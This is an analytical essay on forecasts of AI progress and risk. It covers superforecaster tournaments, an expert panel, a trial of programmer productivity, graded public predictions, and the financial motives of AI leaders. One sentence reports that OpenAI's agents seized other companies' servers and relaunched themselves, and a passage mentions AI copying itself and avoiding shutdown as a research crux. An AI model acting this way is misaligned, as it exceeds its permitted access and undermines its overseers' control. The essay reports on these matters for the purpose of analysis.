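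Only about 30 AI specialists answered these questions, and they were not typical of the field. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement worry about AI. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Very small probabilities are also hard to elicit from anyone. When the Institute asked members of the public about extinction, those who answered in odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages.

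In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that four months of discussion hardly changed participants' minds. They suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when they could not soon be proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried the others were.

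Some participants had a more mundane explanation, which was that many of them barely talked to each other. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast and then waiting more than a week for comments, by which time he had forgotten the details. His dozen teammates mostly used anonymous usernames. So the tournament is weaker evidence than it first appears that the two sides can't persuade each other.

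### Which group was right about AI

The Institute has since scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four concerned AI systems' results on tests, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
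| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for secondary-school students. Even people who worried a great deal about AI had not thought this likely. In a public exchange in early 2022, Christiano gave it an 8 percent chance and Yudkowsky at least 16 percent.

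Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. An outcome with a 2.3 percent probability sometimes happens, but the forecasts erred in the same direction all four times. The four results all depended on the same advances in language models, though, so they count as fewer than four independent tests.

Across all the questions in their own fields, the experts' accuracy was almost identical to the superforecasters'. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. The climate technology experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts were also further off about how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air.

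In both groups, the typical member's forecasts were no more accurate than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it was still no more accurate than assuming the trend would continue.

The Forecasting Research Institute found no link between forecasters' accuracy and how worried they were about long-term risk. It divided participants into four groups by accuracy, and their risk estimates did not rise or fall consistently from one group to the next. The correlations were all close to zero. These results therefore give no reason to trust the more worried forecasters over the less worried ones, or the reverse.

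Someone with a good sense of how quickly models improve can predict a model's score on a mathematics test, but to predict extinction they also need a view about whether people would lose control of a very capable system and what it would then do. No question with a 2024 deadline tested that view. The superforecasters' low score on AI progress is therefore a reason to discount their forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive, but only an indirect reason to discount their low estimates of the danger.

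The participants who best predicted other participants' forecasts gave lower risks. The top fifth of the AI specialists by this measure put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.24 percent, compared with 3 percent for all the AI specialists. But that top fifth was only five people. Hadshar also notes that the superforecasters scored well on this measure because they were good at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another.

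### The panel since 2025

The Institute's current project is a panel that answers new questions every month for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its members as 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, people from AI companies and policy researchers, along with about 60 superforecasters and members of the public. The experts are a broader group than the 30 or so AI specialists who took part in 2022, so differences between the two sets of answers don't all come from experts changing their minds.

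In the survey of April and May 2026, panellists forecast the longest 80 percent time horizon that METR would measure for any AI model by the end of the year. The longest at the start was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, METR published a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. The increase was already more than four fifths of what the median expert had expected by the end of the year, and it came less than three weeks after the survey opened.

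The same survey asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the Institute defined as a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every office occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed and, if so, expected it in 2050. The superforecasters expected it in 2047. The *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that in 2022 superforecasters gave only a 13 percent chance of AGI by 2070, though under a stricter definition that covered all human labour.

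Superforecasters therefore now expect AI to progress as fast as the experts do. In the summer of 2025, both groups also rated AI's likely impact on society by 2040, using a ten-point scale on which electricity is an eight. When they rated it again in the spring of 2026, the superforecasters' average had risen by 0.39 points and the experts' by 0.20.

A month later, panellists forecast the chance of a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put this at 2 percent by 2100 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and 10 percent if it progresses rapidly. In the rapid case, AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work by 2030. Panellists thought smaller disasters were much more likely, with experts giving a 62 percent chance, and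 superforecasters 70 percent, that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

The most recent published survey, from June and July 2026, is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which covered the benefits of AI. The median expert expected American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. Even with rapid progress, experts expected rich economies to grow by only about 5 percent a year in 2050, roughly double the recent rate. So most of these experts expect extremely capable AI, but not the explosive growth that some researchers predict.

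The panel's forecasts are easy to misquote. For some questions, panellists predict what share of the panel will hold a certain opinion in the future, which isn't the probability that the opinion will be true. The Forecasting Research Institute itself first presented one such figure, 23 percent, as the chance of rapid progress by 2030. It corrected both its report and *Introducing LEAP* after a reader objected.

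### A million-dollar problem

The panel's worst forecast so far may be the one about the Millennium Prize problems, though it can't be officially scored yet. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), in August and September 2025 experts gave a 10 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of these problems by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. One panellist supported a low forecast by quoting the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes. The president had said that June that AI was very far from saying "anything serious" about any of the problems.

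On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which is about the equations that describe how fluids move. *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (Daily Baltic, 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November and was 17 million lines of code long. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed every step the next day with several proof-checking programs.

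The panel's question depends on the Clay Institute accepting a solution, which it will not do until at least two years after publication, so the official answer for 2027 will probably be no. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster on the panel, explains his forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He had read the rules and gave 2027 only 2 percent for this reason. He gave 2030 40 percent, twice the panel's median, mostly because Hassabis had said in early 2025 that DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems.

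The two-year rule could justify a low forecast for 2027 and, to some extent, for 2030, but it hardly affects the forecast for 2040. The median expert thought there was a 40 percent chance that AI would not make a substantial contribution to any of these problems within 15 years. AI made a substantial contribution to at least one of them after about a year.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Institute tried harder to bring the two sides together by recruiting 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical, for what it called an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The worried participants were all specialists, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. They read background material chosen to represent both sides, argued online and on video calls, and suggested questions whose answers might change their minds.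 The typical sceptic spent about 80 hours on this and the typical worried participant about 30.

| Median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Both groups moved slightly towards each other, but the worried participants' final figure was still more than 160 times the sceptics'.

The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and could narrow their disagreement. One of the best was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar organisation would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the Forecasting Research Institute calculated that learning the answer to a question like this would be expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap between their forecasts, or one percentage point out of 20.

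Part of the reason is that someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.12 percent would raise it only to about 1.2 percent after seeing evidence ten times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it isn't. To reach 20 percent, they would need evidence about 200 times as likely, and few events short of a disaster are that informative. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents took control of other companies' servers and wrote programs that relaunched themselves. That comes close to the crux the participants had named three years earlier, but by their own estimates, even a clear yes on that question would leave most of the disagreement in place.

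The Institute found little evidence that the groups had misunderstood each other or expected very different things by 2030. They disagreed much more about later decades and about which side had to prove its case. The sceptics thought that predicting extinction was an extraordinary claim that needed strong evidence, and that large changes usually take longer than people expect. The worried participants thought that building something more intelligent than humans was dangerous unless somebody could show otherwise.

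When the question covered the next thousand years, the groups nearly agreed. The worried participants gave a 40 percent chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity, such as extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being, and the sceptics gave 30 percent. Many of the sceptics therefore thought AI was dangerous, but that the danger was far away and people would have time to respond. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, the journal version by Rosenberg and his colleagues (2025), presents the project as a study of the limits of this method. With only 11 people on each side, the exact figures could easily have been different, but the failure to converge matches the much larger tournament's result.

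### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

Experts have also badly overestimated AI. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to do 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* explains that METR decided at random, for each task, whether the programmer could use AI tools. If the programmers had chosen for themselves, they might have saved AI for easier tasks, which would have made it look more useful than it was.

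Before starting, the programmers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24 percent. METR also collected predictions from economists and AI researchers. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the predictions and the result were:

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | 61 |
| AI researchers' prediction | 62 |
| Programmers' prediction beforehand | 76 |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
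| Measured result | 119 |

The programmers took 19 percent longer with AI, yet after finishing they still believed it had made them faster. Because the trial was small, the true slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2 to 39 percent. The programmers also knew their projects unusually well, so AI could help them less than it could help a newcomer. But the trial is strong evidence that people can be wrong about whether AI is helping them, even right after weeks of using it.

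METR began a larger trial in August 2025, but reported the following February that more and more programmers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI (METR, 2026). The people who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, which makes the measured benefit too low. Among programmers who returned from the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, but the margin of error ran from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, criticises posts that presented the 18 percent as a finding. METR thinks AI probably helped programmers more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more (quoted in *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*).

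The trial also bears on the estimate by Anthropic's staff that AI makes them about 12 times as productive. The programmers in 2025 thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, but it had made them 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated its effect by a factor of about 1.5. An error of that size would reduce the Anthropic estimate from 12 to about eight. Nobody knows whether the error would be the same size today, but it would have to be far larger for Anthropic's staff to have gained nothing from AI.

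### Predictions by well-known people

Most experts in the public argument have never entered a forecasting tournament, but some have made predictions clear enough to check. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five such predictions by September 2026. Four were wrong, including Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The fifth, which predicted a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, was right. All five were predictions of rapid progress, so the list can't show whether sceptics have done better.

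The table below lists four predictions from each side, at most one per person. Each prediction had to be public, name a date or a concrete test, and be possible to judge by December 2026. Whether it turned out right or wrong did not affect its selection.

| | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected fast progress** | | |
| Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning will do better than radiologists within five years, so people should stop training them | Wrong; hospitals still train and employ them |
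| Musk, 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Wrong |
| Hassabis, January 2025 | DeepMind may solve a Millennium Prize problem within a year and a half | Narrowly wrong; OpenAI solved one about two months after that |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code within three to six months | Wrong; even Anthropic reported only "more than 80 percent" of its own code in June 2026 |
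| **Expected slow progress** | | |
| Rodney Brooks, roboticist, 2018 | Driverless taxis will spread much more slowly than companies promise | Right; they provided 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024 |
| Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, 2020 | A system that learns only from text can't usefully advise someone facing a bear with only sticks | Wrong; chatbots gave sensible advice within about three years |
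| LeCun, January 2022 | Even a "GPT-5000" won't learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Wrong; chatbots could answer this within about a year |
| Marcus, March 2024 | No massive advance on GPT-4 by the end of the year, and no reliable cure for models making things up | Mostly right, though models that reason at length appeared that autumn |

Eight predictions are too few to rank the two sides, and people tend to remember famous mistakes better than routine successes. But the errors differ in kind. Hinton and Musk were most wrong about work that involves patients, roads and regulators. Hinton later said he had been thinking only of reading images, which is one of a radiologist's tasks. Bender, Koller and LeCun were wrong about what a model could do with text. Hassabis and Amodei predicted progress in mathematics and programming, and they missed their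 dates by much less than Hinton and Musk did.

LeCun chose the table example himself, as something text could never teach. He could reply that a chatbot can give the right answer without understanding tables, and that may be true. But a claim that models lack real understanding is hard to test unless the person making it also says what they will therefore be unable to do. When sceptics have named a task that a user could type into a chatbot, models have often managed it within a few years.

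The more careful studies show the same pattern. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated how well AI would do on tests, while those in METR's trial overestimated how much it would help with real work. A prediction that AI will soon pass a hard test with checkable answers is probably worth taking seriously, even if the date turns out to be a little early, but a claim that AI will replace a profession by a certain year deserves much more doubt.

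### Changing one's mind

Few people with a public position on AI say publicly that they were wrong about its pace. Dwarkesh Patel did so on 13 November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier that year, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

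Patel has interviewed many researchers on both sides, though he isn't one himself, and he had publicly resisted the shorter forecasts. That makes his revision more informative than another warning from someone already alarmed. But it isn't independent evidence, because he was reacting to the same mathematical results everyone else had seen. LeCun had already exempted mathematics from his criticism of language models, so those results gave him little reason to change his view. Patel's inference also depends on AI research being enough like mathematics for the same methods to work.

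Kokotajlo has revised his forecast in both directions. In April 2025 he and his colleagues published a scenario in which AI automates its own research in 2027, and by the end of that year he had moved his median for AGI later, to around 2030. He has since moved it earlier. A forecaster who follows the evidence should sometimes move each way, because one whose revisions always went in the same direction could have predicted the next change and made it already. Frequent revisions are therefore not necessarily a sign of indecision.

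## Money, employers and other interests

Experts may be slow to change their minds because it would cost them money, and each side says this about the other. Ng accuses AI companies of spreading fear to win publicity and favourable rules, while critics of Zuckerberg say he opposes a slowdown because Meta is behind. Many of these interests are real, and some are enormous, but it is harder to show that they explain what people believe, because most of the well-known people in the debate could gain from either position.

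### The charge against people who warn

Ng told Bloomberg TV in September 2026 that the industry had stoked fears of catastrophe earlier in the AI boom and was doing it again, Constantin reports. At the US Senate forum in 2023, he had accused big firms of exaggerating the danger to win regulation that would keep newcomers out. Ng knows the people he is accusing, since he worked with Amodei and Altman earlier in their careers.

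Fear of AI can help sell it, because a product that might endanger humanity must be powerful. Rules can also hurt small companies more than large ones. If safety testing cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it, and a startup with $40 million would spend half. The effect depends on which companies the rules cover. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), Musk replied to Ng that the danger came from computer clusters costing billions of dollars, "not some startup in a garage". A rule limited to those clusters would exempt nearly all startups, though it could still stop one from growing into a serious competitor.

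The timing of Anthropic's warnings looks suspicious. On 1 June 2026, Anthropic announced that it had confidentially filed a draft registration to sell shares to the public. Three days later, it warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors. Amodei published his first essay on pacing in September, and the shares began trading on 19 November. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the company raised a record $81.3 billion from the offering and another $26 billion privately. Each of the seven co-founders has a stake worth more than $20 billion, and the company's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each. If that total includes the founders' stakes, the average for everyone else is at most about $17 million.

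People with so much at stake have a strong interest in what investors think of AI, but it isn't obvious that they gain from calling for a slowdown. Scherer (2026) points out in *The SEC Should Block Anthropic’s IPO to Protect the Public* that Anthropic has made nearly $900 billion in spending commitments, most of which extend into the 2030s. The money it raised in November would cover about 12 percent of that. Most of the rest will have to come from customers, so Anthropic needs its sales to grow very quickly.

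The technology analyst Ben Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, believes that concern about safety motivates the call for pacing, but argues that pacing would also solve several business problems for the frontier companies. Models have improved so fast that other parts of the business have fallen behind, and slower progress would reduce these gaps, which he calls overhangs. Amodei said in September that companies were using perhaps 5 or 10 percent of the technology's possible value, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*. If so, Anthropic could increase its sales for years without building a much better model. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, similarly suggests that spending billions on a race for the most capable model may be a poor sales pitch.

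A slowdown could also protect the leading companies from competitors, an argument critics make in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026). Suppose a rival is six months behind the leader. If both halve their speed, the rival will need a year to reach the leader's current position, so the lead will last twice as long. If only the leader halves its speed, the rival will catch up in a year. Amodei wants limits that apply to all frontier companies, which resembles the first case and would suit Anthropic. Anthropic's 14-day wait is closer to the second case, because no competitor has to match it. The wait is better evidence of sincerity than the essays, though 14 days is a small sacrifice.

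### Signs that the fear is real

Robert O'Callahan, a programmer, says he signed the employees' letter because he agrees with it. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) says he believes that everyone he knows who signed is sincere. He suspects that people who look for hidden motives are partly afraid of what it would mean if the signatories were serious, though this is also a guess about hidden motives. He can vouch for only some of the more than 1,100 signatories, but other evidence supports him.

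Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused the companies of gambling with people's lives. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said Coxon was right. According to The State of AI, Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", put the chance above 10 percent within the decade, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. A company trying to impress investors might call its product dangerously powerful, but it would hardly want a senior employee to say that it doesn't know how to make the next one safe. Ng regards the wave of warnings that followed as a campaign, but The Next Web's reporting found that people were imitating one another, not coordinating.

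Forlini cites a Financial Times report that some staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute have sought counselling or taken time off because they fear their work could do serious harm. LeCun calls such fears "paranoia", which also assumes that people really have them. He describes Amodei's and Altman's statements that AI could kill everyone as "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". If he is right, the companies either are bad at publicity or mean what they say, which is awkward for Ng's position. Warnings could still impress investors while frightening the public, but they would be a considerable risk for a company that wanted both favourable rules and popular support.

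Anthropic's warnings have already been used against it. In October, New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, asked the company to pause its share sale, citing its own statements that AI capabilities may be outpacing society's ability to understand and control them (Scherer, 2026, *Block the IPO*). Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better*, concludes from the offering documents that the company is rightly worried about its regulatory future. In those documents, Anthropic also warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society". This adds little evidence that the company is sincere, because companies selling shares have to disclose serious risks, and investors can sue if they don't.

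Altman's behaviour doesn't fit the idea that the warnings were a way to sell shares. OpenAI had also filed preliminary paperwork in June, but Randall (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*, reports that Altman called a listing "ill-advised" in September, the same month that Amodei called for a slowdown and Altman backed him. Altman may have had financial reasons for waiting, but he still put off the sale that the warnings were supposedly meant to promote.

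Ng's charge is weakest against people who don't work for the companies. When Ng made it in 2023, Hinton answered that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger, and called this a data point that didn't fit the theory of a big-tech conspiracy. Hinton had joined Google in 2013, when it bought his company for $44 million, and he was 75 when he left, according to Fortune (2023). Resigning was probably a smaller sacrifice for him than it would be for a researcher of 35. But he had no product to promote, and he told the New York Times that Google had behaved responsibly, so he doesn't seem to have been acting out of resentment either.

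### The charge against dissenters

Ng's interests fit his complaint closely. *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Chuck Schumer's office, lists him as managing general partner of AI Fund, which starts and finances AI companies, the kind of small firms that expensive rules would hurt most. AI Fund published the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), in which Ng calls the fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped", on its site. He also founded DeepLearning.AI, which sells courses on AI. But Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, appointed him to its board in 2024, so he also has ties to a company that would profit if Anthropic used regulation to keep out competitors.

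LeCun chairs AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to develop world models as an alternative to large language models. The company will attract money and staff more easily if people believe that language models are a dead end. In 2023, when he still worked for Meta, he gave a different reason for opposing the warnings. According to Business Insider, he told Hinton that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to protect their business by banning open research and open models. The word "inadvertently" means he was not accusing them of self-interest. Meta was then the best-known American company releasing open-weight models, so his principle coincided with his employer's interest.

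Huang's interest is the simplest, because faster development increases demand for Nvidia's chips. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Huang calls having to choose between speed and safety "a false choice". That may be true of some products, but a supplier would say so even if it were false.

Zuckerberg's critics focus on Meta's position in the race. Barmann (2026), in *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down*, thinks Zuckerberg is trying to stop anyone from hindering Meta while it catches up with its competitors. As the example of the six-month lead showed, a company that is behind has good reason to oppose a slowdown that applies equally to everyone. Zuckerberg answers that Meta delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it safe. In ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), he adds that AI companies face "significant liability" if their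 models cause harm.

Zuckerberg also told NBC News that there was "plenty of commercial incentive to get this right". Meta's history gives some reason for doubt. According to Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026), Meta had agreed a month earlier to pay about $18 billion to settle claims by dozens of states that it had misled consumers about how its social media could harm children and teenagers. The settlement doesn't prove the claims. But if they were true, neither customers nor the threat of lawsuits prevented the harm, although liability did eventually make the company pay.

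Most of these people could also explain the opposite position by self-interest:

| | Could gain from a slowdown because | Could lose from a slowdown because | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Rivals would take longer to catch up | Anthropic needs fast growth to meet its spending commitments | For |
| Zuckerberg | Meta could catch up if only the leaders slowed down | Meta would stay behind if everyone slowed down | Against a coordinated one |
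| LeCun | Limits on large language models would give AMI Labs more time | Broad rules could also restrict AMI Labs and open research | Against |
| Ng | Amazon has a stake in Anthropic | Rules could burden the startups he finances | Against |
| Huang | No obvious reason | Customers might buy fewer chips | Against |

LeCun's interests explain little about his opinion, because they could just as easily have explained the opposite one. If he had called for a pause on large language models, critics would surely have said that he wanted to hold back his competitors. Huang is the exception, because it is hard to think of a slowdown that would help Nvidia.

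Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so their price may provide some evidence about whether a speed limit would help or hurt the company. If the shares rise compared with those of other technology companies whenever Congress moves closer to passing one, investors presumably think it would help. A fall would suggest that Amodei is asking for something that costs him money. A single rise or fall wouldn't settle much, because investors might also be reacting to other news that day.

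### Which came first

A financial interest can't have caused an opinion that a person held before acquiring the interest. The well-known speakers in this debate have expressed their views for long enough that readers can check which came first.

| | Early public statement | Later interest |
|---|---|---|
| Ng | 2015, at Baidu: compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars | 2018: launched AI Fund |
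| Amodei | 2016, at Google: co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, on preventing AI accidents | 2021: co-founded Anthropic |
| LeCun | 2019, at Facebook: argued that AI would not seek to preserve itself unless people built it to | 2025: founded AMI Labs |
| Bengio | 2023, at the University of Montreal: signed the pause letter | 2025: founded LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safe AI |

All four people formed their opinions first and then built organisations that suited them. LeCun even criticised language models while his employer, Meta, was spending heavily on them. Ng, Amodei and LeCun already worked for large technology companies when they made their early statements, so they did have interests. But those companies all wanted AI to succeed, and that shared interest can't explain why their employees disagreed about its dangers.

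An interest acquired after forming a view can still make that view harder to change. If LeCun became convinced that language models could reach human-level intelligence, he would have to tell his investors that they had backed the wrong method. If Amodei changed his mind, he would have to tell his staff that the company's founding purpose was a mistake. When either of them interprets new evidence in a way that suits his company, readers have more reason to check his reasoning than they did ten years ago.

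### Whether employers predict opinions

Where people worked clearly predicts whether they signed the July 2026 letter. About 10 percent of Anthropic's staff signed on the first day, compared with at most about 2 percent at Google DeepMind. Anthropic may influence what its staff think, or they may have felt safer signing something their chief executive had also signed. Worried people may also choose to work there.

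Self-selection alone can produce a large gap between companies in how many of their researchers are worried. Suppose that 20 percent of AI researchers are seriously worried, and that worried researchers are four times as likely as others to join a certain company. Half of its researchers will then be worried, even if nobody changes their mind after arriving. At another company, which worried researchers are half as likely as others to join, the share will be 11 percent. To separate self-selection from the employer's influence, someone would have to ask the same people for their views before they joined and again a few years later.

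Signatories often hold views that their employer's position would not suggest. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* and commented that AI "is progressing at a rate that our society might not be ready for". Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment and risk, also signed. Zhao doesn't flatly contradict Zuckerberg, because someone can want the government to develop tools for pacing and still oppose a coordinated slowdown now. But signing a public warning is unlikely to help an employee's career while the chief executive is complaining about talk of doom.

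John Schulman's signature counts against the theory that leading AI companies support rules in order to shut out new competitors. He is chief scientist of Thinking Machines, a much younger and smaller company than OpenAI or Google, and would have reason to fear rules that protected the leaders. He signed the letter anyway, and said he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. Edward Hughes, chief scientist of a startup called Inherent, also signed. Neither risked much, because the letter's request is mild, but they had little to gain from shutting out new competitors.

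Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award for their research on deep learning. According to VentureBeat, Hinton and LeCun both rejected the claim by Gary Marcus and others in 2022 that deep learning had hit a wall. A year later, they disagreed about its dangers. Both worked for large technology companies when their views diverged, while Bengio, who agreed with Hinton, was at a university. No one could have predicted this split from their shared research or from the type of employer each had.

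Interests may still affect researchers' views, because these cases are famous partly for being surprising, and researchers who quietly agree with their employers go uncounted. In interviews, academics have been more sceptical about explosive growth than company researchers, though interests are only one possible reason. Knowing where researchers work probably helps to predict their average opinion as a group, but not much to predict what any one of them believes.

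### Motives other than money

LeCun told Forlini that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He called it "super toxic". He noted that Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the movement's best-known funder. Amodei denies being an effective altruist, and Anthropic says its employees hold a range of views. Forlini adds that many of the company's founding staff are sympathetic to the movement's ideas and that Amodei has attended its events.

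Belonging to a movement can bias people. Their friends may share its beliefs, and they can lose those friends if they start to doubt. Coefficient Giving is also a major funder of AI safety research, so many researchers at nonprofits would have to find other work if everyone decided the danger was imaginary. But people also join movements because they already agree with them, as when someone convinced that AI might kill everyone seeks out others who think so.

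Thompson objects to the movement's philosophy more than to its social life. He argues that counting everyone who might ever live as heavily as people alive today makes almost any caution seem justified. That is a problem for some arguments for caution, but when Bostrom counted only people alive today, he still found that waiting months or a few years was usually best if the risk was high.

Researchers also become attached to their own ideas. LeCun has promoted world models for years, and he predicts that language models will fall short without them. Amodei helped write the 2020 paper *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which showed that language models improve predictably as developers make them larger. He predicts that future versions of these models will soon be extremely powerful. Each man's forecast makes his research look important. Both would probably care less about money than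 about having spent their careers on the wrong method.

Some dissenters seem to be protecting the field. LeCun thinks talk of extinction is destructive for the public and bad for the industry, and Business Insider reported in 2023 that he feared regulation could kill off open-source AI. AI researchers have reason to worry about their reputation, since governments cut their funding in the 1970s after earlier promises failed. But concern for the field can also lead someone to favour caution. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island did lasting damage to the American nuclear industry, and a researcher who fears something similar for AI might want companies to slow down.

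### Arguments and testimony

Someone's motive for making an argument doesn't affect whether it is right, so dismissing arguments because of who made them would discard good ones along with bad. Ng finances small firms, but his point that fixed costs weigh most heavily on them is still correct. Readers can test Zuckerberg's claim that the market rewards safe agents by checking whether customers leave companies after an accident.

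Motives matter more when a speaker asks people to take his word for something. Amodei says AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer, and part of his evidence is inside Anthropic. METR's outside assessment means readers rely less on his word, though Anthropic redacted some of what METR saw. Huang's assurance that companies will pause when they notice a problem has no comparable support. A statement against the speaker's interest deserves more trust than one that serves it, so Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence is more informative than a company's statement that its safeguards are strong.

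On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and would not bend to "business nor political pressure". He may well mean it, but he was predicting how he would act under a pressure he had never faced. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that can appoint four of the seven directors, is a partial safeguard. However, NPR reports that the seven co-founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders support them. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees might therefore unite against the trust in a dispute over whether to delay a model. The promise will be easier to believe once Anthropic has held back a valuable model for months while its competitors released theirs.

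## How much weight an expert statement deserves

A reader who can follow an expert's argument can judge it without knowing anything about the expert. But much of the dispute about AI depends on claims that outsiders can't check, such as how much faster research inside Anthropic has become, or whether language models lack something that intelligence requires. For those claims, readers have to decide whom to trust. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), lists five kinds of evidence that can help a layperson choose between experts who disagree:

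1. The arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other.
2. How many other experts agree with each of them.
3. What other experts think of their competence, including degrees and awards.
4. Their interests and biases.
5. Their track records.

### Arguments, awards and track records

A layperson can sometimes check an argument's premises, such as a calculation of expected deaths. More often the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only specialists can assess them. One example is whether AI software has improved faster than research effort has grown. Even then, a layperson can watch how the experts argue. If one expert answers every objection while her opponent leaves several unanswered, that is some evidence that she knows more.

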